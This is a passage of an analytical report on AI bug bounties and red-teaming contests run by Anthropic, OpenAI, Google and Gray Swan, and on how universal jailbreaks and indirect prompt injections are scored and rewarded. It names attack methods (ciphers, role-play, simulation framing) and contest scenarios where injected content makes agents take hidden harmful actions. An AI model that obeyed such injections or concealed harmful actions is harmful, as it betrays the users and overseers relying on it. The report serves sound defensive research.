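*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated reward programme for Google's AI products in October 2025. Rewards depend on the damage and the product. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000. Google also rewards reports of model parameter theft, some phishing attacks and persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. An outstanding report can bring the total to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

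SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems, but the forum critic gives prompt injection as an example of how someone might cause the harmful actions that Google does reward. Both reports can be right if Google judges the consequence rather than the technique. An injection could then earn $20,000 if it changed the victim's account, but nothing if it only made Gemini write something odd. Because these rates do not rise when a method also works in other products, a tester with a general method would do best to demonstrate it once, in the product with the highest rate.

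Google says it excludes content problems because a reward programme is the wrong format for them. It asks users to report them through its products instead, with details of the model and the context. Google can study these reports in bulk, but it pays nobody to turn them into tests. By the time of the announcement, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related findings over about two years, so bug hunters could still earn rewards with jailbreaks excluded.

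Most other developers offered less when the Future of Life Institute compared seven of them in mid-2025. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. The institute found no relevant programme at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

### Anthropic's first universal-jailbreak bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Testers would attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system and the results.

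Constitutional Classifiers work as a pair. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", the company's term for a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic can cover a new danger quickly by changing the list and generating new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively participated. It gave them ten forbidden questions and asked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic first put the same questions to a model without safeguards. A language model turned that model's answers into a checklist of key information for each question, then scored the testers' answers against it. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Payment rose with the number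 of questions answered, and testers could usually revise their entry once after learning which answers had passed.

The requirement for detail matters because a bounty that only checked whether the model had refused would pay for attacks that produce useless answers. Disguising a request often makes the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such disguises on graduate-level science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

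Sharma and colleagues require breadth because the attacker they fear most is a novice who needs help with every step of a long process and cannot spot mistakes. In their illustrative model, this novice has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle because it works across the steps. The definition of a universal jailbreak therefore measures how much an attack would help a novice today, and Anthropic did not design it to identify findings that would remain useful to testers.

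None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in the required detail, although nine answered more than six. Anthropic still paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about working time. The team estimates that testers spent roughly 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they earned about $20 an hour on average.

Some of that money went to testers who exploited weaknesses in the scoring. The most successful testers often reworded a question until it was no longer clearly harmful, or got the model to write so much that it gained points through length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system and that testers had naturally targeted it. These exploits helped Anthropic improve the grader, but they also mean the number of answered questions overstates how much dangerous help the testers obtained.

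### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants passed at least one level. These participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. In total, 13,960 users tried it.

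Anthropic's jailbreak challenge had no prize money for the first two days. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. People could use a different prompt at each level to win the smaller prize, as HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes.

Nobody passed all the levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their entries universal, one borderline and two not universal. The participant with the borderline entry had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the prompt substantially for some others. Anthropic paid both announced prizes and another $25,000 for the two winners who had qualified for neither, for a total of $55,000. All four successes came after the offer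 of money, but participants had also had more time by then to learn how the system worked, so the results don't show what effect the prizes had.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could work against a fixed target. In real use, it could have updated the classifiers as it learned and watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Participants also had an automated grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. The grader had faults and refused to assess about 10% of submissions on the fourth question. Anthropic reassessed the entries of two people who had stopped one level short, and estimated that reruns would have changed 0.26% of all grading results.

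The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for forbidden words. Anthropic promised to use the results in later versions, and the next version addressed weaknesses of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifier reading the answers could miss disguised material because it did not see the prompt. They replaced the classifier that read only prompts with one that reads the prompt and answer together. They attribute the discovery to additional testing of the older system, so it is unclear how much the public challenge contributed.

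Anthropic has also turned attacks from its red-teaming into repeatable tests. Cunningham and colleagues measured new classifiers against a held-out set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from testers whose work had never gone into the training data. Reusing exchanges this way gives even an unsuccessful attempt some lasting value. But Sharma and colleagues had already noted a limit when they reran old attacks on improved classifiers. The testers had aimed those attacks at a different system, so a low success rate may partly reflect that no one was trying to beat the new one.

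### From $15,000 to the current offers

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised its maximum bounty to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme closed within days, and its participants moved to an ongoing programme for the new Claude Opus 4. By January 2026 the maximum had reached $35,000, and the forum critic also lists this as the current offer.

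Cunningham and colleagues report that, besides changing the maximum, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each additional answer with at least three quarters of an unguarded model's detail. This addressed a weakness in the first bounty, which gave testers no reason to improve an answer once it had half that model's detail. Anthropic also replaced four of its eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their checklists, to practise on.

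OpenAI began later and has relied on a single large prize. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. The terms of *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) were almost the same, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation.

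OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and dropped the prize for several prompts. If an attack had an independent 80% chance on each question, it would clear all ten questions 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. The real difference could be much smaller, because the new questions may be harder and an attack that works on one question probably has a better chance on the next. A continuing programme with a $50,000 prize followed in July 2026 and was still on OpenAI's website in late October.

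| Programme | Questions | Top reward | Payment for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 10 | $15,000 | Rises with the number answered |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 8 | $20,000 | $10,000 for the first to pass by any method |
| Anthropic, as described in January 2026 | 8 | $35,000 | Rises with the number answered, but steeply favours universal attacks |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 for several prompts; other awards at OpenAI's discretion |
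| OpenAI, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | A fixed challenge | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

The two companies also define "universal" slightly differently. For Sharma and colleagues, it means a prompting approach, which may be automated, so a program that writes a new prompt for each question could qualify. OpenAI's published rules up to April 2026 required a single prompt. Taken literally, they would give the full prize for a fixed piece of text that worked on every question, but at most a discretionary award for a program that could generate endless variations, even though the program would be far more useful for testing future models.

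### What the criterion leaves out

A universal jailbreak works across topics, but only within one field and on one list of questions. Anthropic gave its testers the questions in advance, so they could adjust an attack until it worked on that list. The borderline entry in the public challenge came close to this. Testing the method on a second, secret list would show whether it carried over to questions its author had never seen. The choice of questions also matters, because winning an all-or-nothing prize depends on the hardest one. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

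Neither company asks testers to show that an attack works on other models. This is understandable, since a developer is mainly paying to protect its own product and may not want people attacking a competitor's. But OpenAI's programme also moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 without announcing any extra reward for a jailbreak that defeated both. OpenAI could run each winning attack on its own older and newer models at little cost and pay extra for those that also work there.

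The criterion also doesn't address how long a jailbreak keeps working, and developers can block a reported one quickly. In June 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that by 1 July a new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, and a close variant might succeed more often.

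Older jailbreaks sometimes still work on newer models. The security company 0DIN keeps a collection of known jailbreaks, and Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many worked on successive Anthropic models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before testing was finished, so 11 is a minimum. The decline suggests that most of these attacks would have been poor long-term investments, while the 11 that still worked were probably more informative than their original price reflected, a difference that a list of answered questions would not have shown.

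A universal jailbreak does well on one component of durability, because the developer already has the questions, prompts and scoring method and can easily rerun the attack on each new version. The jailbreak can also reveal a general weakness that outlasts the prompt. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after finding two broad classes of attack, and the new design held up better against testers who were free to invent other kinds. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions.

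In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit those they find in Fable 5. The scale grades how much capability an attack adds, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could use it as a weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026). This is more informative than a pass or fail, but it still measures present danger. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the draft counts a jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what widely available tools already allow. The same attack will therefore score lower as other tools improve, even if it remains a good test of whether safeguards work.

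### Partial awards

Under an all-or-nothing prize, a tester whose attack works on nine of ten questions has a reason to keep quiet while working on the tenth. The developer learns nothing in the meantime, and may never learn of the attack if the tester gives up. Published partial awards lead testers to report such results sooner. They also reduce the tester's risk, as some invented figures show.

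Suppose a tester expects to spend 20 days, with a 10% chance of clearing the whole list of questions and a further 30% chance of clearing most of it. A $25,000 prize for the whole list is worth $2,500 on average, or $125 a day. Doubling the prize to $50,000 raises this to $250 a day, the rate used earlier for one-off prompts, but the tester still has a 90% chance of earning nothing. If the developer kept the prize at $25,000 and guaranteed $5,000 for clearing most of the list, the tester would average $200 a day and have a 60% chance of earning nothing, and the developer would spend less than by doubling the prize.

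OpenAI's discretionary awards provide much less of this reassurance. If the same tester thinks there is a one-in-three chance of receiving the $5,000, the average falls to $150 a day. Discretion lets a developer reward something it didn't anticipate when it wrote the rules, and Anthropic used it generously after the public challenge. But testers have to decide whether to begin before they know how generous the developer will be.

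Partial awards can also go wrong, as they did in Anthropic's first bounty. About $92,000 went to attacks that fell short of the goal, some of which had mainly exploited the grader. Anthropic later cut the rewards for less universal attacks, which reduces that waste but treats the number of answers as the best measure of value. A method that gets every model to answer six questions could be more useful than a prompt that gets one model to answer eight. A developer could pay for the six answers and add a bonus if the method works on other models, which the developer can test itself.

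### What an unclaimed prize shows

When nobody wins a universal-jailbreak bounty, the developer has some evidence that its safeguards are strong. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried, for how long and against which system. The system in Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on its Claude website, so testers were attacking a version the company could not have sold. The public challenge used a more practical version, and one person found a universal jailbreak within a week.

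The most recent system that Cunningham and colleagues tested withstood about 1,736 hours of work without a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries occur at random at a steady rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than one every 579 hours. It is still consistent with a universal jailbreak that takes 600 hours to find on average. At the maximum reward of $35,000, finding one in that time would pay about $58 an hour, which may not attract the best specialists. A well-funded attacker could easily afford 600 hours of work.

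Comparisons between systems are also uncertain when successes are this rare. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the latest system, compared with two in 226,000 queries on its predecessor. If the latest system were exactly as vulnerable as its predecessor, testers would still have a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. The evidence that both systems improve on the original classifiers is stronger, though still based on few successes.

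The hours bounty hunters put in also may not represent those of other attackers. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. An outsider who saw only the unclaimed bounty would have wrongly concluded that no such jailbreak existed.

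A bounty for universal jailbreaks also reveals little about narrower ones. Security Point Break (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic said at the time that preventing them completely was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect. Within days, Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak that led to the export controls, and the security specialist Katie Moussouris judged it easy, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026).

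## Scoring contest attacks by how widely they work

A bounty can price each report separately, but a contest has a fixed prize pool and often hundreds of entrants, so it needs a rule for turning attacks into points. Testers will fit their work to that rule. Most contests so far have mainly counted "breaks", meaning successful attacks on a particular model in a particular scenario. A break usually scores the same whether the attack works once on one weak model or repeatedly on a dozen strong ones.

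### What contests count

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs large public contests on a platform called the Arena. Gray Swan says its first contest, in 2024, drew 631 participants, who attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian told entrants to break as many models as possible, as fast as they could.

The company's Agent Red Teaming contest (ART) followed in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants tried to make agents break their own rules by chatting with them or by using indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the $171,800 pool as follows.

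| Prize | Amount | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Total breaks | $86,000 | The 40 to 100 entrants with the most breaks, by week and overall |
| Share per break | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their breaks |
| First to finish | $25,800 | The first person to break every target in a given week on a given model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 entrants who find the most harmless requests that agents wrongly refuse |
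| Newcomers | $5,000 | The first 50 new entrants to score a break |

About three quarters of the money therefore depended on the number of breaks. An entrant could score only once for each scenario on each model, but the rules let them reuse one attack in every scenario and on every model. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 split among 3,000 breaks comes to $5 each. At that rate, a tester would need 50 breaks to earn the $250 a day used in earlier examples, and reusing an attack is the easiest way to get them. Only the over-refusal prize required entries to differ meaningfully from one another regardless of model or scenario.

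Croft recounts in *Agent Red-Teaming* that Gray Swan broke ties by speed, so one contestant who tied for first place with 924 breaks came fourth. Since 924 is exactly 21 models times 44 scenarios, the leaders may have run out of things to break. A count of breaks could no longer separate the best testers, and the rules didn't measure how good their attacks were.

Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, a $20,000 contest in May 2025, kept the prizes for most breaks and for finishing first. It also ran some submissions on several prewritten test cases, which is a modest check of how widely an attack works. Gray Swan's much smaller *DEF CON 33* contest offered four $250 prizes for the attacks a panel found most interesting. A panel can recognise an original idea that counting breaks would miss, but it could not have read the tens of thousands of successful attacks that ART produced.

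In the LLMail-Inject contest, teams sent emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it take an unauthorised action. For an attack to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, the attack had to get past the defences, and the assistant then had to call a tool with the right details (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Microsoft's *Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered $10,000 in prizes. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level, and teams earned bonuses for solving a level early and for solving one that few others managed. The contest received 370,724 submissions from 224 teams, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), and a one-person team won by solving 36 levels. The bonus for rarely solved levels made difficult attacks worth more without requiring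 the organisers to predict which levels would be difficult.

The 2024 capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, rewarded success against many defences. Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, then tried to extract the secrets other teams were guarding. This gave attackers a reason to look for methods that work against defences they had never seen.

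*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that rewarded short prompts. More than 500 people attacked ten models and five defences. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that models read. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge also won $200, but an entrant lost that prize if someone else found a shorter one. The top seven scorers shared a further $14,600. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the mobile-phone industry's trade association, GSMA, ranks entrants by completed tasks and breaks ties by success rate, so failed attempts can lower an entrant's rank.

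Testers can exploit each of these rules.

| What earns points | Useful effect | How a tester could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The developer hears of failures early | Arrive with known tricks already written |
| Number of breaks | Testers cover many scenarios | Paste one template into every scenario, starting with the weakest models |
| Shortest prompt | Testers strip an attack to its essentials | Cut words and retry until a fragile version succeeds once |
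| Few attempts | Testers think before they submit | Rehearse elsewhere and skip hard tasks |
| Many defences beaten | Testers look for general methods | Collect defences that share one weakness |
| Rarely solved levels | Testers try hard targets | Agree with rivals to leave a level alone until late |

### The indirect prompt injection contest

The most detailed results come from a contest that Gray Swan ran with several developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. Excluding exact duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is about one success in 31 attempts, and $4.63 of prize money per success.

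The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The entrant controlled one piece of material that the agent would read, such as a review or a comment in a file. The results exclude four of the scenarios, which belonged to a trial round.

To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. For example, the agent might mark an email about an important deadline as read so that the user would miss it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only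 the program and two used only the language model.

Entrants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and in 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted, and against Opus in 13. Attacks worked more often on tool-use agents (4.82% of attempts) than on agents operating a computer (3.13%) or writing software (2.51%). A model's score on a graduate-level science test only weakly predicted its robustness.

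These rates do not measure the danger to an ordinary user. Entrants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. The organisers also asked some suppliers to turn off the filters that normally surround their models. But an agent may read thousands of documents a day, so even a success rate of 0.5% could matter.

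The attempts were also uneven. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, and entrants could choose which models to attack. But the organisers hid the models' names and gave each person a different default model. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and those that faced more people did not have clearly higher success rates. This makes it less likely that Opus looked strong because few people attacked it.

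### Which attacks worked on other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested how widely successful attacks transferred across models. They took up to nine attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each attack once on each of the 13 original models and two more. Four of the 15 models could not process images, so they were tested on only 2,449 of the attacks. The test took about 39,000 runs.

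Attacks that had broken Opus, the most robust model, transferred best to other models. The 44 such attacks in the sample succeeded in 44% to 81% of runs on each of the other models. Of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Even with no successes in 276 attacks, the true success rate on Opus could be as high as about 1%.

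The earlier ART contest showed the same one-way pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) concludes that transfer can roughly measure an attack's strength. It also finds that models from one developer tend to fail in similar ways. A score that counts every model separately would therefore give too much credit to an attack that beats three versions of the same product.

Attacks often failed when the team reran them on the same model they had broken, although reruns on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. Contest rules make such failures likely because entrants can try an attack repeatedly and submit only the attempt that worked. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and it would then earn as much as one that works every time.

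The reruns also help to rule out luck as the main explanation for the successes on Opus. If most of the 44 attacks had been flukes, very few would have worked a second time. The attacks may not all be independent discoveries, though, because entrants could develop an attack on one model and adapt it for another. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may make transfer look more common than it is.

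The rates for each target also need careful reading, because the team included attacks taken from the target itself. Opus failed against 2.5% of the full set, or about 67 attacks. If at least half of the 44 attacks taken from Opus worked on it again, they account for at least 22 of those failures, and attacks from all the other models succeeded on Opus less than 2% of the time.

### Making hard breaks worth more

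A contest could reward stronger attacks by dividing each break's points by the target model's attack success rate. A break of Opus, the most robust model, would then earn 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 points, 17 times as many as a break of Gemini, the weakest, which would earn 1 ÷ 0.085 = 11.8.

If every break earned one point, 1,000 average attempts would earn 5 points on Opus and 85 on Gemini, so a tester who wanted to win would attack Gemini. With the weights, a Gemini break still earns one point, but an Opus break earns enough that the same effort yields 85 points on either model. A tester who is unusually good at attacking robust models would then do best by attacking them.

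The weights also change how much of the pool goes to breaks on each model. Opus received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 19,600, which implies roughly 60 successes on Opus and 1,670 on Gemini. If Gray Swan had split the $40,000 equally among all breaks, those on Opus would have earned about $280 in total and those on Gemini about $7,700. With the weights, breaks on Opus would have earned about 60% as much as those on Gemini, which is close to the ratio of attempts on the two models.

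But the factor of 17 depends on how the organisers measure difficulty. Entrants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13, so a weight based on scenarios would make a break of Opus worth only 2.8 times as much. Counting the other models an attack defeats would also give a smaller ratio. An Opus attack would beat between five and ten of the other 12 contest models on average, and the Qwen3 attacks beat several too. The larger weight makes sense as payment for effort, since robust models take many more attempts to break, but it greatly exaggerates the difference in how many models each kind of attack can test.

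Success rates also depend on who is attacking. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, entrants succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 23.8% on the same task with the PromptGuard filter. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Perhaps the people who tried the defended version were more skilled, or had already practised on the undefended one. Under inverse weights, a successful attack on the defended version would have earned less than one on the undefended version.

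Contestants could manipulate the weights. Someone who had broken a model could flood it with useless attempts, which would lower the success rate of attacks on it and raise the break's value. If the organisers based each week's weights on the week before, contestants might hold back attacks until they were worth more. Organisers could limit the first problem by counting the share of people who break a model instead of the share of attempts that succeed, provided they could stop people from opening extra accounts. They could also set the weights before the contest by running a secret collection of old attacks on every model. Those weights would be less accurate for new kinds of attack, but contestants could not change them.

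A large weight also makes earnings more uncertain. With only about 60 successes on Opus, one lucky attempt could decide a prize. Taking the square root of the 17-to-1 ratio would reduce it to about 4 to 1, which would still make the robust model an attractive target. Rerunning each attack ten times and awarding points in proportion to its successes would further reduce the role of luck. The attack that works 5% of the time would then earn, on average, a twentieth of the points for a fully reliable one.

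### Paying once for a family of attacks

Even with weights, an entrant can collect many payments for one idea. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of attacks with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios. In the largest group, one person had submitted 63 versions of one template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. If every break had earned an equal share of the pool, the template would have earned about $290, and a completely different attack that worked once would have earned $4.63.

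Still, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which made it broader than almost any other attack in the contest. Its author deserved more than the reward for a single break. But after the first dozen versions, the developers learned very little from each additional copy, far less than they would have learned from 63 different attacks.

One experiment suggests how much this difference can matter. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that learn to write prompt injections. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). One program, PISmith, broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then trained a separate copy of the model to resist each set of attacks.

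The model trained on PISmith's larger collection had the weaker defence, failing in 47.5% of cases against the most effective of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to repetition, because each program tended to reuse a strategy that had worked. The test was small, with 19 failures versus 11 on 40 tasks selected as known weak points, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The attackers were also programs, so the experiment doesn't show how paid people would behave, although a program rewarded for each success has much the same incentive as a contestant paid for each break.

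Paying once per family requires deciding which attacks belong together, and similar wording is a weak basis for that. When RL-Hammer's developers rewarded it for varied text, it satisfied the check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words. A contestant could do the same by hand. Instead of comparing wording, He and colleagues sort successful attacks by the strategy they use to override the user's instructions, and give a bonus for a success that can't be explained by earlier strategies.

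Even without cheating, the boundaries between attack families are somewhat arbitrary. Dziemian and colleagues linked attacks whose similarity score exceeded 0.8, while the ART team used 0.9, which would split the same collection into more families. Both teams put two attacks in the same family if a chain of similar attacks connected them, even when the two had little in common. Under this rule, an original attack could lose its payment because other people's submissions happened to link it to an older one. Reviewers should therefore check the families before using them to decide payments.

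Organisers also have to decide who gets paid when several people find the same family of attacks. One of the five families in the injection contest contained 19 attacks from nine people. Paying only the first person would make entrants race to submit again, while equal shares would encourage late entrants to copy. A contest could pay most of the award to the first person and the rest to anyone who extended the attack to new scenarios or models.

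The following invented example combines these rules. Ana breaks the weakest model 20 times with one template. Ben finds two unrelated attacks on the most robust model, and Chloe finds five unrelated attacks on the weakest. For the last column, which also rewards breadth, the organisers run one attack from each family on a secret set of scenarios and multiply the family's points by 1 + 10s, where s is the share of those scenarios in which the attack works. That share is one half for Ana's template, one quarter for each of Ben's attacks and zero for each of Chloe's.

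| | One point per break | Weighted 17 to 1 | Weighted, once per family | With the breadth bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 34 | 34 | 119 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ranking by number of breaks puts Ana far ahead and Ben last. Scoring each family only once lowers her total too much, since it treats a template that works in half the scenarios the same as an attack that works in one. The bonus puts her slightly ahead of Chloe. Ben's 119 points look excessive, but using the square root of the weight would give him about 29, and he would still win comfortably. An organiser could reasonably choose other numbers, as long as it published them before the contest.

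If contestants received a new score after every small change, they could gradually work out what the secret scenarios contained. Limiting each family to a few scored submissions would help. The contest could award the basic points immediately and add the breadth bonus after it closed, so that nobody holds back a working attack to improve it.

Testing one attack per family also requires fewer runs. Running all 8,648 successful attacks ten times on 15 models would take about 1.3 million runs, nearly five times as many as the contest itself. If reviewers could group the successes into 500 families, the same test would take 75,000 runs.

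### Why simple breaks should still earn something

A contest that paid only for widely transferable attacks would miss some useful findings, because models can have weaknesses of their own. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, the most successful strategies against agents using tools differed from those against agents writing software, with one exception across the three settings. The models with downloadable weights were also vulnerable to strategies that ranked lower overall. A model with an obvious flaw that no other model shares could score well on a test built entirely from universal attacks.

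Real attackers have no reason to prefer sophisticated methods. An old trick that works on a cheap model used by thousands of companies is worth reporting even if it fails on Opus, and it may become a useful regression test for the cheap model. Organisers also need many ordinary attempts on weak models to estimate how much harder strong models are to attack.

Small prizes can attract people who will later find harder attacks, which is presumably why ART offered $100 awards to newcomers. These payments need not grow with the number of breaks. A contest could pay a fixed amount for the first few distinct failures each person finds on any model, then use the rest of the pool to reward difficulty and breadth. Chloe would then earn something for each of her five attacks, but Ana would have no reason to submit her template 20 times.

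### Turning contest attacks into benchmarks

ART's organisers used its results to build a benchmark for comparing models. Almost 2,000 people had made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. A stricter automated judge filtered the successes, and the organisers then took up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios.

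Many of the contest attacks worked on models that had not taken part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports results for 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario raised the success rate to nearly 100% for most models. In a later talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of the organisers put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%.

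A benchmark made this way has the same imbalance as the contest. The 2,679 attacks from the injection contest include 344 that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that had broken Opus, because entrants broke Gemini more often. Attacks that broke weak models rarely work on strong ones, so the average makes strong models look more robust than they are. Reporting results separately for each source model or weighting attacks by difficulty would avoid this.

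Both benchmarks are largely private so that developers can't train on the attacks and criminals can't use them on real products. Gray Swan has published the injection contest's scenarios and judging software, along with 95 attacks on Qwen3 that failed on all the models with secret weights. It shares the rest selectively with developers and government institutes. Withholding that part from the public should keep the benchmark useful for later evaluations, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026).

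Attacks can become outdated even if they are kept secret. By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, according to the company's *GPT-Red* (2026). A model can saturate these tests and still be easy to attack in other ways. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence and revises after each failure, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks from a public benchmark had succeeded in 2% of cases, while the team's adaptive search succeeded in 96%.

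On 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the automated search found a working attack in 69% within 800 tries, while at least one human contestant succeeded on every combination. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

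A fixed list of attacks is much better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore argues that security tests must keep changing and recommends contests as one source of new attacks.

Gray Swan plans to update the injection benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and models. In October 2026 it opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest was again about indirect prompt injection and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. If Gray Swan divided the money mainly by number of breaks, as ART did, the larger pool would have raised the reward for both easy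 and hard attacks. Google's bounty data suggest that experienced testers move to difficult work when rewards for it rise relative to those for easy work.

The scenarios and judging software may stay useful longer than the attacks, because a developer can use them with attacks invented after the contest. Gray Swan and its partners wrote both, while the prize money went to people who supplied attacks. Gray Swan's 2025 rules also required contestants to write every submission by hand, so they could not enter a program that generates new attacks.

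## Paying for reusable bug-finding tools in software security

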